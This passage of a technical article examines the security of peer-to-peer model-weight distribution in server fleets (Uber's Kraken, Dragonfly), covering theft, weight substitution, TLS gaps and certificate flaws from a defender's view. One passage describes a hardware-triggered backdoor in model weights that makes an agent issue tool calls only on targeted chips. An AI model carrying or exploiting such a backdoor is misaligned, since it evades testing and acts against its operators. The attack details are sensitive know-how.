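# Security of peer-to-peer distribution of model weights inside a server fleet

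## Why fleets copy model weights from host to host, and what can go wrong

Peer-to-peer distribution copies a large file to many computers by having each computer that has received part of the file pass that part on to others. Operators of large server fleets adopted it to distribute software packages, and the same tools now distribute the weights of AI models because they are fast. A fleet that serves a popular model may need the same hundred gigabytes or more on several hundred machines within minutes, which is hard to supply from a single store. The drawback is that every machine in the fleet becomes a server that holds files worth stealing, offers them to other machines and accepts data from those machines.

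### Weights, and why every host holds a copy

A trained model consists of a modest amount of program code and a very large set of numbers, the weights, whose values are set by training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, singled out weights for protection because they combine the results of expensive data, algorithms and computation. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but RAND estimates that using a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights also needs some computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure, which an attacker might be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

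Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, does not change the model's weights. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe them as frozen at this stage. All the machines that serve one model (the hosts) can therefore use identical files. Peer-to-peer distribution depends on this, because a host can then get the same weights from a neighbour as from the store.

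It would be simpler to keep one copy in a central place and let the hosts read it over the network as they work, but the arithmetic rules that out. In a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, the processors must read the full set each time they produce a token. For 70 billion weights at two bytes each that is 140 GB per token, as Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs DRAM?*, point out. The memory mounted beside an Nvidia H100 processor delivers 3.35 TB per second, at which rate the read takes about 0.04 seconds. A network link of 200 gigabits per second would need 5.6 seconds, and users expect a whole reply in roughly that time. Atmer and colleagues regard the duplication as waste and propose to circulate a single copy as light through loops of optical fibre. That is a design on paper, and for now hosts keep their own copies. (The largest models need more chips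 than one host may have. Operators then split the weights across several hosts, and each host needs its share.)

Hosts also load weights often. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens when a new service starts, an idle model comes back into use, the operator adds hosts to meet demand, or a new machine replaces a failed one. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports that hosts must also reload the full model when its weights are updated or the operator changes how it is divided among processors. It measured startup times of around 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion weights and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. A model that was already running began its reply in under a second.

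The Chinese company DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 hosts, and 278 at the peak, to serve two of its models over one day in February 2025, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). When demand fell at night, it moved some of those hosts to research and training, and it returned them to serving users by day.

### One store, two hundred hosts

The store from which the first copy in a fleet comes is the origin. It might be a company's own storage service or a public model library such as Hugging Face. Pavan Madduri, an engineer writing for the CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software), takes the case of a 130 GB model and a cluster of 200 hosts. If each host downloads separately, the origin must send

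130 GB × 200 = 26,000 GB = 26 TB.

If the origin sends one copy, about 130 GB, and the hosts share it among themselves, the origin sends 99.5% less data.

The time needed to download 26 TB depends on the origin. Google Cloud's *Quotas & limits* lists a default ceiling, for most customers, of 200 gigabits per second for data leaving its storage in one region, and the service may slow down or reject requests above that. At 200 gigabits per second, 26 TB takes a little over 17 minutes and 130 GB takes about 5 seconds. Current models can be much larger. Zhu and colleagues put the files of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 805 GB, and 200 separate downloads of them would take about an hour and three quarters at the same rate.

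Each of the 200 hosts still receives 130 GB, so sharing still moves about 26 TB across the network, but nearly all of it now travels over the links between hosts. Each host that joins adds another link, so the capacity to supply the file grows with the number of machines that need it.

An operator could instead pay for a faster store, which helps up to a point. Google customers can request a higher quota, and one of Google's storage types has a default of 1,000 gigabits per second per zone, which would cut the transfer time for 26 TB to about three and a half minutes. But any single source has a maximum speed, which its readers share. Uber's central registry for software images, the packaged programs that Uber installs across its clusters, could not keep pace as the clusters grew, even with the load split up and caches in front. The same pattern appears on much faster hardware. Zhu and colleagues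 measured one processor sending weights to another in the same rack at 825 GB per second. When eight readers read from that processor at once, each got about 104 GB per second.

### The vocabulary of sharing

Peer-to-peer systems cut a file into chunks, fixed-size parts that hosts transfer and check one at a time. Wang and Gibb, in *P2P Docker Image Distribution in Hybrid Cloud Environment with Kraken*, give 4 MB as the typical chunk size in Kraken, the system Uber built to replace its registry. A 130 GB model would then make 32,500 chunks. A peer is a host that both downloads chunks and serves them to others, and it can start serving as soon as its first chunk arrives. A peer that holds every chunk of a file is a seeder. The coordinator is the central service that tells peers which hosts to download from. It is called a tracker in Kraken and a scheduler in Dragonfly, the open-source system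 in Madduri's example.

A hash function computes a short value, called a digest, from any amount of data. Changing even one bit of the data changes the digest, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to construct other data that has the same digest. A host that already has the right digest can therefore check a chunk no matter which machine sent it.

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the standard way to encrypt a network connection, and web addresses that begin with "https" use it. Normally only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a cryptographic key. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. A service called a certificate authority signs the certificates. All the hosts accept its signatures, so anyone who can get it to sign a certificate for them can pass as a member of the fleet.

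### Three harms

Kraken descends from BitTorrent, a protocol that strangers use to share files over the internet. According to Uber's documentation, BitTorrent's designers had to plan for malicious peers, while Kraken is designed for speed in a stable environment. That assumption is reasonable for a company's own fleet, but it no longer holds once an attacker breaks in.

The first harm is theft of the weights. RAND catalogues 38 routes to theft, including eavesdropping, the expansion of access that an attacker already has, and additional, less secure copies of the data. A fleet of 200 hosts has many copies whether or not its hosts share them, but sharing adds a network service on each host that sends out its copy on request. RAND also says that the size of the files helps defenders, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Size probably helps less inside a peer-to-peer fleet, where it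 is normal for a host to pull 130 GB from its neighbours. It still helps at the boundary, where the data would have to leave the company. Theft matters only for weights that the developer keeps private because, as RAND says, there is no value in guarding particular copies of a public model.

The second harm is substitution, in which a host loads altered weights in place of the genuine ones. It threatens both public and private models. An attacker can add a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only in chosen circumstances. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company CertiK that exploits small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic. On the targeted hardware, the altered weights cause an AI agent to make tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other software. Testing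 the model on a different chip could therefore miss the backdoor. There is no known victim, but the demonstration is a strong reason to check a file's bytes as well as the model's behaviour.

In a pollution attack, which is cruder than substitution, a peer sends out corrupt chunks. Receiving hosts that check digests discard the chunks and lose some time, while hosts that don't check them load the corrupt weights.

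In the third case, the attacker uses the distribution software itself to break into other hosts. Every peer runs a program that accepts connections and writes files to disk, and all the peers usually run the same one, so a single flaw may expose the whole fleet. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) examined Dragonfly and found that a remote peer could manipulate the file systems of other peers, which might let it run code on them. The review also found weak integrity checks on shared files, so Dragonfly was open to substitution as well.

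### Four attackers

What an attacker can attempt depends on where they stand.

| Attacker | Theft | Substitution | Break-in to other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone listening on the internal network | Yes, if chunks travel unencrypted | Only with the power to alter traffic as well | Only with that power and a software flaw |
| Intruder on one host | Yes | Yes, by serving false chunks | Yes, given a software flaw |
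| Intruder on the coordinator | Indirectly, by admitting a hostile machine as a peer | Yes, by steering hosts to a hostile peer | Yes, given a software flaw |
| Insider with ordinary access | Yes, by requesting the files | Yes, if allowed to publish files or run a peer | Yes, given a software flaw |

An attacker who can eavesdrop on traffic between hosts can often alter files as well as copy them. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59410* reproduces a warning from Dragonfly's developers about an attacker who cannot join the peer network. Because peers sent some traffic unencrypted and integrity checks were weak, that attacker could sit between two peers and replace good files with malicious ones. Dragonfly 2.1.0 fixed the flaw. CNCF's *Dragonfly TAG-Security Security Assessment* asked why the project supported unencrypted connections, given how little overhead TLS adds.

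An intruder on one host can read the weights stored there, whether or not the fleet uses peer-to-peer distribution. If it does, the intruder also controls a legitimate peer, with its certificate and its place on the coordinator's lists, and may be able to request models that this host never served. Intruders routinely move from a first machine to others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an attacker who started on one data-processing machine and reached several internal clusters over a weekend, though by using stolen credentials rather than distribution software.

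The coordinator is a valuable target even if it stores no weights, because the other machines act on the information it sends. An intruder who controls it can see which peers hold which files and direct every host requesting a model to a machine of the intruder's choosing. Digests limit the damage if hosts get them from another source. If the coordinator also supplies the digests, the intruder can distribute false chunks with matching digests.

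An insider is an employee or contractor whose job includes some use of the fleet, such as logging in to a host or starting a program on it. Insiders don't need to break in, and the usual defences do little against them because the connection is encrypted, the certificate is genuine, and the chunks pass every check. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. To guard against an insider who requests the files, a fleet needs a rule about which host may fetch which model, and a component that enforces it on every request.

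## How each downloading host becomes a server

Companies used peer-to-peer copying in their data centres years before they had large AI models to distribute. In the early 2010s every Facebook web server ran the same program file of about 1.5 GB, which Facebook replaced nearly every working day. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck) reports that BitTorrent copied each new version to all the servers, in dozens of clusters at four locations, in roughly 20 minutes. Facebook configured BitTorrent to favour peers in the same cluster and the same rack (a cabinet of servers), which reduced traffic between sites.

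Facebook later sent machine learning models the same way. It handled them as configuration data, the settings it sends to its servers thousands of times a day, and some of the models ran to gigabytes. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (muratbuffalo, 2016), drawing on the company's 2015 paper, describes how a tool called PackageVessel distributed these large files over BitTorrent. Kraken and Dragonfly keep BitTorrent's central idea that a host serves the chunks it has while still downloading the rest.

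### Why the file travels in chunks

Three formulas in eBay's *BitTorrent for Package Distribution in the Enterprise* show how much this idea matters. Suppose that one machine needs a time *t* to send the whole file to another, and that *N* hosts want it. A single server whose network link is no faster than theirs takes

*t* × *N*.

If each host passes the file on only when it has all of it, the number of copies doubles in every period of length *t*, and the total time is

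*t* + *t* × log₂ *N*.

Cutting the file into *R* chunks shortens this to

*t* + (*t* × log₂ *N*) / *R*.

For the 130 GB model and 200 hosts, with links that carry 0.3 GB per second, one copy takes 433 seconds, and log₂ 200 is about 7.6. A single server needs 24 hours to supply all the hosts. If hosts pass on only complete files, distribution takes 62 minutes. If they pass on the model in 32,500 chunks of 4 MB, it takes 433.4 seconds, a tenth of a second longer than a single copy.

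The last formula assumes that all links are equally fast and that every host always has a chunk that some other host lacks. Much of the engineering in Kraken and Dragonfly is meant to approach this ideal.

If hosts waited until they had received and checked the complete file before serving any of it, distribution would again take 62 minutes. Avoiding that delay creates a security problem, because hosts have to serve parts of a file before they can check the whole file. Any check therefore has to work on single chunks.

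### One file through Kraken

Uber began using Kraken in early 2018 and published its source code in March 2019 (Wang, Gibb and Liu, *Introducing Kraken, an Open Source Peer-to-Peer Docker Registry*, 2019). The first version ran on existing BitTorrent software. Uber then wrote its own software, based on the BitTorrent protocol, to tie it more closely to its storage and to have more control over performance. BitTorrent peers ration their uploads partly according to what each peer gives in return, which is less necessary inside one company.

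Kraken distributes software images, each made up of a few large files called layers. An operator can pack weights into a layer like any other data. Suppose an operator has done this and uploads the result.

The upload goes to a component called the proxy, which passes each file on to the origin. In Kraken the origin is a small group of machines that keep files on disk and act as permanent seeders, with a storage service such as Amazon's S3 behind them. Kraken computes a score for each machine from its name and the file's digest, and the machines with the highest scores (two in Uber's example configuration) store the file. Any component can repeat the calculation, so Kraken needs no directory of where files are. The machines check on each other every 30 seconds, and if one fails three checks in a row, its requests go to the healthy machine with the next highest score.

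Another component, the build-index, maps the image's readable name to its digest. Uber advises using a new name for every version, because a reused name can still point to the old digest just after the change. An operator who reused a name could end up with the new weights on some hosts and the old weights on others.

Every host runs an agent, a program that imitates an ordinary image registry at a local address, so the rest of the host's software works as it did before. When the host needs the model, the agent announces to the coordinator which file it is downloading and receives a list of other hosts that have announced the same file, some with all of it and some with only a part. According to Wang and Gibb, the list contains 50 hosts. The agent opens connections to hosts on the list, up to ten per file in the example configuration. Kraken sets no limit on how many files a host downloads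 at once, so a host that fetches a model stored as 13 files could have 130 connections open.

From this point the peers arrange the transfers among themselves. Each connected host checks which chunks its neighbours hold and requests the ones it lacks. Chunks are about 4 MB and travel in both directions. As soon as a host has received one chunk from an origin machine, it can supply that chunk to its other neighbours. When the last chunk arrives, the agent announces itself as a seeder, and the coordinator includes it in the lists for later hosts. With the example settings, the coordinator keeps each announcement for five hours.

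The same configuration limits each host to downloading about 300 MB per second and uploading about 200 MB per second. Hosts that all start together can't average more than about 200 MB per second from one another, because another machine has to upload every byte a host downloads. Any additional speed has to come from the origin machines. If they contribute little, downloading 130 GB takes nearly 11 minutes.

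Kraken's designers did not have files of that size in mind. Uber caps files at 20 GB and does not endorse production use above 100 GB. Because connections are limited, hosts downloading the same file use up each other's connections, which become free only when downloads finish. A small file takes seconds, but a very large one takes minutes, and a host that joins in the meantime may find no free connections. Uber recommends splitting such files into parts of less than 10 GB. Large models usually come as a set of files anyway, although CNCF (2026) notes that single files on Hugging Face regularly exceed 10 GB.

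### One file through Dragonfly

Dragonfly started at the Chinese company Alibaba, and its developers now intend it for models as well as software images. Madduri (2026), in *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, reports that Dragonfly accepts addresses on Hugging Face and ModelScope, another large model library. An operator therefore doesn't need to pack weights into an image.

The small installation in CNCF's *Lightweight Dragonfly deployment* (2026) has three kinds of program. A scheduler acts as the coordinator, a seed peer fetches files from the origin, and a client runs on every host. Larger installations add a manager, which stores settings and gives operators a console.

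When a program on a host needs the model, it sends a request to the local client. The client works out the task ID, which Dragonfly uses to identify the file being distributed, and contacts the scheduler. If no peer has the file yet, the seed peer downloads it from the origin. Dragonfly's *Architecture* calls the seed peer the root for the entire cluster, since the other hosts' copies normally derive from the one it downloaded.

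The scheduler then chooses parents for each host, meaning the peers it will download from. It arranges the hosts in a directed acyclic graph, in which no path from parent to child leads back to its starting point. This prevents a ring of hosts that all wait for one another. A host can download from several parents and serve several children at the same time.

Dragonfly's client downloads up to 32 chunks at once by default, according to *Dfdaemon*, which lists the client's settings in version 2.5.0. The client reports each finished chunk to the scheduler, and other hosts can fetch that chunk long before the client has the complete file. A host shares what it downloads unless the operator turns sharing off.

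The settings also assign the client seven network ports on every host. One takes requests from other peers, two carry chunk data, and the others serve a local proxy, health checks and statistics. An intruder elsewhere in the fleet can probe each open port for flaws.

If the scheduler finds no suitable parent, it tries again every two seconds, and after three failures the host downloads directly from the origin. Dragonfly's *Scheduler* gives 200 as the default limit on hosts doing this for one file. That limit covers every host in Madduri's example cluster, so a severe enough scheduling fault would leave the origin to serve the full 26 TB.

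This fallback also weakens security, because it works only if every host can reach the origin and, for a private model, has credentials that the origin accepts. An operator who turns the fallback off can close the origin to all machines except the seed peers. Downloads then fail whenever the scheduler can't supply a parent, which some operators will consider the worse problem.

Newer work has changed how the scheduler ranks parents. *Empowering Dragonfly*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Dalian University of Technology, Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud, describes the method. The scheduler assigns each peer a few others, and the peer sends them small probes to measure the delay. Peers also report the size of each chunk they download and how long it took. The scheduler uses these reports to predict how fast a future transfer between two hosts would be, and a learning algorithm improves the prediction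 with data from neighbouring peers. The training and the predictions run outside the scheduler so that they don't compete with it for computing power.

The designers use this method to manage congestion, but an intruder can exploit it. A compromised host that delivers chunks quickly will rank well as a parent and attract more children, without falsifying anything. An intruder who controls several hosts can also have them submit favorable reports about each other.

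### Tree, scheduler or random graph

Kraken's designers considered three ways to connect the hosts: a tree, a central scheduler that decides every transfer, and a random graph. The choice determines how fast files spread, how many machines each host connects to, and how much of the distribution an intruder on the coordinator can control.

In a tree, each host receives data from one parent and passes it to a few children. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* describes the example that Kraken's designers had in mind, a Facebook system for configuration files. A central component, the distributor, places each host in the tree by notifying the parent that it has a new child. The parent notifies its children of each update. A child that wants the content requests it from the parent, which first fetches it from its own parent if necessary.

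The distributor handles only these short messages, while the hosts send the files to each other. One distributor can therefore support about 40,000 hosts, compared with 2,500 for Facebook's previous system. The largest practical file size also grew from 5 MB to 100 MB.

Trees suit small files better than large ones, and a 130 GB model is more than a thousand times the size of a 100 MB file. A parent with two children has to send everything twice, so each child gets half of the parent's upload speed. With Kraken's example limit of 200 MB per second, each child would receive 100 MB per second, and 130 GB would take about 22 minutes. About half the hosts in such a tree have no children, so their upload capacity goes unused.

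If each parent has only one child, the tree becomes a chain, and no parent has to split its bandwidth between two children. Zhu and colleagues copied weights along a chain of eight GPUs, and each copy still arrived at more than 700 GB per second. But one failed host cuts off every host behind it until the coordinator repairs the chain.

In a tree where each parent has two children, a host exchanges data with at most three others, and an operator could in principle block all other connections between hosts. An intruder can do the most damage near the root. In a tree of 200 hosts, a compromised machine just below the root supplies about 100 others, directly or through other hosts. If those hosts don't check what they receive, one false chunk from that machine reaches all of them.

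Facebook's engineers reported that peer-to-peer systems are hard to debug because it is unclear which machines a given request passed through. Even in a tree, where every host has exactly one source, investigators will have the same difficulty tracing a corrupt chunk to the host that introduced it, unless the coordinator records each host's parent.

A central scheduler can do better than a fixed tree because it can use its records of the whole fleet to pick the best source for each chunk. Uber objected to the amount of work this takes. In the version of Dragonfly it examined, one or a few machines called supernodes coordinated the transfer of every 4 MB chunk. Sending the 130 GB model to 200 hosts takes 6.5 million such transfers. Uber expected the supernodes' processing power to limit the whole cluster, and performance to fall in proportion to the file size or the number of hosts.

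That criticism is old and may no longer apply, because Dragonfly has replaced the supernodes with schedulers, which choose a host's parents and let it fetch many chunks from them. The current design seems to lie between the one Uber rejected and the one it adopted.

Dragonfly's central scheduler evaluates the peers and removes those that behave abnormally, which could help to isolate a host that sends out corrupt data. An intruder who takes over the scheduler can use the same control to, for example, assign a hostile parent to one chosen host and leave the rest of the fleet alone. Such an attack would be much harder to notice than one that redirects every download.

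Uber chose the random graph for Kraken, whose coordinator gives each new host a random selection of peers. In the resulting network, every host has about the same number of neighbours and no host is far from any other. Distances are short because the number of hosts within reach multiplies at each step. A host with ten neighbours has up to 90 more hosts two steps away, 810 at three steps and 7,290 at four. These groups overlap in practice, but a fleet of 2,600 hosts is still only four or five steps across. According to Uber's analysis, even if thousands of hosts join in the same second with only one seeder, each can reach at least 80% of its maximum speed in theory, and 60% with the software as written.

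The drawback is that any host in the cluster may eventually connect to any other, because a host gets a new random list of peers for each file. The operator has to allow all of these connections. An intruder who controls one host also gets up to 50 addresses with each request and learns that those machines hold a certain model.

No ordinary host is in the position of a machine near the top of a distribution tree, which supplies every host below it. If a host's ten neighbours supply it equally, a compromised neighbour provides only a tenth of its chunks. That is still 3,250 chunks of a 130 GB model, and hosts that don't check them would spread any false ones to the rest of the fleet in a few steps.

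An intruder who captures Kraken's coordinator gains about as much as one who captures a central scheduler, even though the random graph removes most of the coordinator's workload. The coordinator no longer decides where each chunk comes from, but it still decides which hosts find out about each other, so an intruder could fill all 50 places on a list with hostile machines.

### How fast it is

In Uber's published 2019 test of Kraken, 2,600 hosts downloaded a 3 GB image at the same time. The image had two layers, which makes 5,200 downloads. Five origin machines and five coordinators served the hosts. Each host was limited to 0.3 GB per second, so none could download the whole image in less than 10 seconds.

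| Share of downloads complete | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 18 seconds |
| 99.9% | 22 seconds |

The hosts received 7.8 TB in total. If the five origin machines had sent all of it at 0.3 GB per second each, the transfer would have taken almost an hour and a half.

The median equals the theoretical best, so the speed limit, rather than Kraken, held back the typical host. A minimum of 60% of full speed would mean that every host finished within 17 seconds, but about 50 of the downloads took more than 18 seconds, and about five took more than 22. A few late hosts hardly matter for ordinary software, because the others can start work without them. They matter more when an operator has split a model across several hosts, because none of those hosts can answer users until the last one has its share.

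Figures from daily use are consistent with the test. At the time of the release, Wang and colleagues reported that Uber's busiest cluster distributed more than a million files a day, including 100,000 of 1 GB or more. At peak load, it distributed 20,000 files of 100 MB to 1 GB in under 30 seconds. They said one cluster could support at least 8,000 hosts, and Uber has since raised that figure to 15,000 in its documentation.

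It is uncertain how far these results apply to current models. The test image was about a fortieth of the size of a 130 GB model, and Uber warns against files that large. The test also limited speed to 0.3 GB per second, while a 200-gigabit-per-second network link carries about 80 times as much. At such speeds, a host's disks or digest computation may become the bottleneck before the network does, which the test would not have revealed. Dragonfly's summary of the 2025 paper gives no transfer speeds, so there is no newer result to compare with Uber's. The 2019 test does show that thousands of hosts can supply each other at close to the speed of their links, with only a handful of central machines.

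### How long the chunks stay

A host remains a server after its download finishes, and the settings determine for how long. In Uber's example configuration, the agent drops a finished file from memory if nothing reads it for five minutes, but the file stays on disk and the agent reopens it when another peer requests it. A periodic cleanup deletes files that have been idle for six hours.

Dragonfly keeps files far longer. By default, version 2.5.0 keeps them for 720 hours (30 days) after the last access, and they survive a restart of the client. The scheduler also keeps its record of a peer's copy for 720 hours, and it restarts the count whenever another host downloads from that peer. Regular downloads may therefore keep a popular model from ever expiring.

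The client deletes files early only when the disk reaches 90% full, and it stops when usage falls to 70%. A host with 10 TB of disk space could collect nearly 70 models of 130 GB before the client began to delete any early.

Keeping copies is useful because a host that restarts can load the weights from its own disk, and when the operator adds machines to meet demand, every host that has kept the file can help supply them. But the number of copies then depends on how many hosts have run the model in the past month, rather than how many run it now. If a model runs on 200 hosts at a time and the operator moves it around a fleet of 1,000, all 1,000 may end up with the weights on disk. Operators do move hosts between jobs, as DeepSeek does every night. An intruder who breaks into a machine now used for research could therefore find the weights of a model the machine stopped serving weeks ago,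 and the machine will still send them to peers that request them.

Shutting down the program that runs the model doesn't remove this copy, because the distribution client stores it in its own directory. According to Dragonfly, its manager can clear the peers' caches. However, the lightweight installation that CNCF describes leaves the manager out by default, so its operators would have to clear the hosts some other way or set a shorter retention period in advance. A shorter period slows distribution somewhat but loses no data, since a host can fetch a deleted file again from the origin or from its neighbours.

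## How hosts identify each other and encrypt the connection

A host that keeps a model on disk for 30 days will send it to any peer that requests it, so the rule for who counts as a peer determines which machines can get the model. The loosest rule accepts any machine that can reach the port. Mutual TLS is stricter because each machine must also prove, during the TLS handshake, that it holds the private key for a certificate signed by the fleet's certificate authority. The handshake also sets up encryption for the connection.

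### A handshake between two peers

Suppose that host A wants chunks from host B. The operator has given each host a private key, which never leaves the host, and a certificate that contains the matching public key and the host's IP address. Both hosts also have the certificate authority's own certificate, which lets them check the authority's signatures. They open the connection with an exchange called a handshake, which works as follows in TLS 1.3, the current version.

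1. A sends a greeting, the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods it supports. It also picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, where *g* is a publicly known value in a suitable number system.
2. B picks its own secret *b* and replies with *g*ᵇ. A computes (*g*ᵇ)ᵃ and B computes (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ, which are the same value, *g*ᵃᵇ. A listener sees only *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, from which it should be infeasible to compute *g*ᵃᵇ. Both hosts derive their encryption keys from the shared value, and everything after this point is encrypted.
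3. B sends its certificate, asks for A's, and uses its private key to sign a digest of all the messages so far.
4. A checks that the certificate authority signed B's certificate, that the certificate has not expired, that it contains the address A meant to contact, and that B's signature matches the public key in it.
5. A sends its own certificate and a signature made the same way, and B checks them.

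In an ordinary web connection, the client usually names the site it wants and only the server presents a certificate (MoQ, 2025).

A host sends its certificate to everyone it talks to, so an attacker can easily copy it. The signatures stop the attacker from using the copy to impersonate the host, because signing the messages of a new handshake requires the private key. Without signatures, an attacker between A and B could also run a separate key exchange with each host, decrypt everything that arrives from one and re-encrypt it for the other.

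A can compare B's certificate with the address it contacted. B accepts connection attempts from any host, so it has no expected address to compare with A's certificate. Unless the operator has programmed a further check, B verifies only that A holds some certificate from the right authority. B's software can read the address in A's certificate, but TLS itself does not act on it.

The handshake also can't detect an intruder who controls the other machine, because the intruder can use that machine's private key. It doesn't establish whether A is allowed to have this particular model, so that requires a separate rule.

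A thief who steals B's private key still can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because the hosts choose new values of *a* and *b* for each connection and discard them afterwards. The thief can, however, impersonate B from then on.

### Protecting the coordinator but not the chunks

Every peer connects to a coordinator and to other peers. An operator can use mutual TLS on either kind of connection without the other. The coordinator connection is easier to protect because there are few coordinators and the messages are tiny.

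In a 2019 talk, Kraken's engineers said that mutual TLS covered the central components but that traffic between peers did not yet use TLS. They were not worried about integrity, and Kraken identifies each file by its digest, which lets a host detect altered data.

That argument holds for integrity, provided the host has the right digest, but it doesn't address confidentiality. An eavesdropper can copy every chunk without altering it, so every digest will still match.

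The eavesdropper also needs to watch only one host's network link. A host that downloads a 130 GB model from ten neighbours gets a tenth of it from each, but all 32,500 chunks pass over that host's link. Someone who can copy the traffic there, for example by changing the settings of the switch the host connects to, obtains the complete model from a single download. A hostile machine that joined as a peer would have to announce itself to the coordinator, which could log the request, but copying traffic from the link leaves no entry in that log.

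In a fleet of 200 hosts, using TLS only for the download from the origin encrypts just 0.5% of the bytes the hosts receive, because the rest come from other hosts.

Uber's engineers reported that Kraken did not use TLS between peers as of 2019, but this may have changed. An operator can check a given installation by recording a few seconds of traffic between two agents. A TLS connection opens with handshake messages that standard network analysis tools recognise, so a chunk transfer that starts without them is probably unencrypted.

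### What Dragonfly's settings protect

Dragonfly's client has more kinds of connection than Kraken's agent, and its settings differ between them. Dragonfly's reference configuration for version 2.5.0 is a sample file that lists the client's settings with their usual values. In this file, all the certificate settings for mutual TLS are commented out, so the client ignores them.

| Connection from a Dragonfly client | Settings for mutual TLS | State in the reference configuration |
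|---|---|---|
| To the manager | Yes | Commented out, and the sample address begins with "http" |
| To the scheduler | Yes | Commented out |
| To another peer's request port (4000) | Yes, for both sides | Commented out |
| To another peer's chunk port over TCP (4005) | None listed | Default for chunks |
| To another peer's chunk port over QUIC (4006) | None listed | Available as an option |

An operator who copies this file unchanged therefore gets no mutual TLS. Filling in every certificate setting protects the requests that peers send to each other on port 4000, but the file has no such settings for the two ports that carry the weights. Dragonfly's *Security* guide has the same gap. It describes a handshake before a client connects to the manager or the scheduler, but none between clients.

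TCP is the ordinary protocol for reliable delivery over a network and has no built-in encryption. QUIC is newer, and ESnet, the network that serves the US Department of Energy's laboratories, describes it as a combination of TCP and TLS. According to comments in Dragonfly's configuration, TCP suits local networks and QUIC suits long or unreliable routes. This advice is about speed, but hosts within one data centre that follow it will use TCP and therefore have no built-in encryption.

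Chunks sent over TCP may still be encrypted, because a program can run TLS on top of TCP, as web servers do. In the source code for version 1.3.4 of the client (Dragonfly, 2023), the client selects a TCP or QUIC downloader for each chunk it needs and passes it the other peer's address, the chunk number, a host identifier and the task ID. None of these is a key, a password or a certificate. If the downloader authenticates itself at all, it must get its credentials from somewhere else, such as the client's general configuration, which the client also passes to each downloader at startup.

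Other evidence is mixed. Dragonfly lists "transmission encryption" among the abilities of dfget, its download command, but the phrase could refer to the connection with the origin or to transfers between peers. The messages that carry chunks follow Dragonfly's *Vortex Protocol*, which labels each item with its type and length and can run over either an encrypted or an unencrypted connection. The older client is more concerning. *DragonFly2 Security Assessment*, the Trail of Bits audit (Płatek and Alws, 2023), cites a comment in that client's chunk-download code indicating that TLS was permanently disabled. Dragonfly has since written a new client in another programming language, but its configuration still lacks a certificate setting in the same place. An operator with private weights should assume that TCP chunks are readable until a traffic capture shows otherwise.

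### Encryption without identity

Switching to QUIC would ensure that the connection is encrypted, but the client may not check whose certificate it has received. The guide for Quinn, a QUIC library, includes a short piece of code that makes a client accept any certificate, with a warning not to use it in production. Developers are tempted to use it whenever they have no convenient way to supply proper certificates. With this code, QUIC still protects against eavesdroppers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can redirect traffic. The attacker can present a homemade certificate, and the client will accept it and set up an encrypted connection to the attacker.

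Dragonfly's QUIC port needs a certificate, but the reference configuration has no setting for one. The client might reuse the certificate for port 4000 or create its own at startup. If it creates its own, other peers can't verify it in the usual way because no common authority has signed it. Before relying on QUIC for private weights, an operator could test whether peers verify certificates by placing a machine with an unrelated certificate between two of them and checking whether the transfer succeeds.

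Even when an operator chooses QUIC, some transfers may use TCP. In version 1.3.4, if the client has no QUIC port on record for the peer it wants to download from, it logs a warning and uses the TCP downloader. The warning refers to a "grpc downloader", which makes it harder to recognise. The fallback keeps downloads going when hosts have different settings, but whoever supplies the peer's details could also force a transfer onto TCP by leaving out the QUIC port.

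Dragonfly's manager encrypted some connections without checking the other side's identity. The manager can fetch files before hosts need them, which it does by contacting software registries over TLS. GitHub's *Dragonfly's manager makes requests to external endpoints with disabled TLS authentication* (2025) reports that two of these connections skipped certificate verification and that users had no setting to enable it. An attacker on the network path could pose as the registry and send the manager invalid data. One of the two connections retrieved an authentication token, a temporary password, so the attacker might also have collected login details. Dragonfly's developers fixed this in 2023 by letting operators specify which certificate authority to trust.

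A related flaw affected very small files, which the scheduler itself downloaded from peers. The code hard-coded "http" in the address, so these transfers were unencrypted even if the operator had configured TLS elsewhere. The developers made the protocol configurable, and Płatek and Alws accepted that as a fix, though it protects only operators who set the protocol to HTTPS.

Dragonfly runs a proxy on each host, and programs on the host send their downloads through it so that Dragonfly can fetch the data from peers. If a program uses HTTPS, the proxy can see what it is requesting only by posing as the destination, which requires a certificate in the destination's name. By default, the proxy generates its own certificate authority. Nothing else trusts this authority, so programs that use the proxy have to turn off certificate verification. Alternatively, the operator can create a certificate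 authority, make the host trust it, and give the proxy the authority's private key.

With verification off, a program accepts any certificate, including one from an attacker who gets between it and the proxy. This is less serious when the program and proxy run on the same host. The second method keeps verification on but puts a key on the host's disk that can sign a certificate for any destination. If an operator installs the same authority on every host, an intruder who copies the key from one host can impersonate any website or internal service to all of them. Giving each host its own authority limits the damage to the compromised host.

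### How a host gets its certificate

Mutual TLS is only as reliable as the certificate authority's decisions about whose certificates to sign. Dragonfly's manager once acted as the authority for its fleet, and Płatek and Alws found that it would sign anyone's certificate.

To obtain a certificate, a peer generated a private key and sent the manager a signing request containing its public key and a list of IP addresses for the certificate. The peer signed the request with its private key, and the manager checked the signature to confirm that the sender held the matching private key. If the list was empty, the manager filled in the address the request came from. Otherwise, it accepted the listed addresses without checking that they belonged to the sender.

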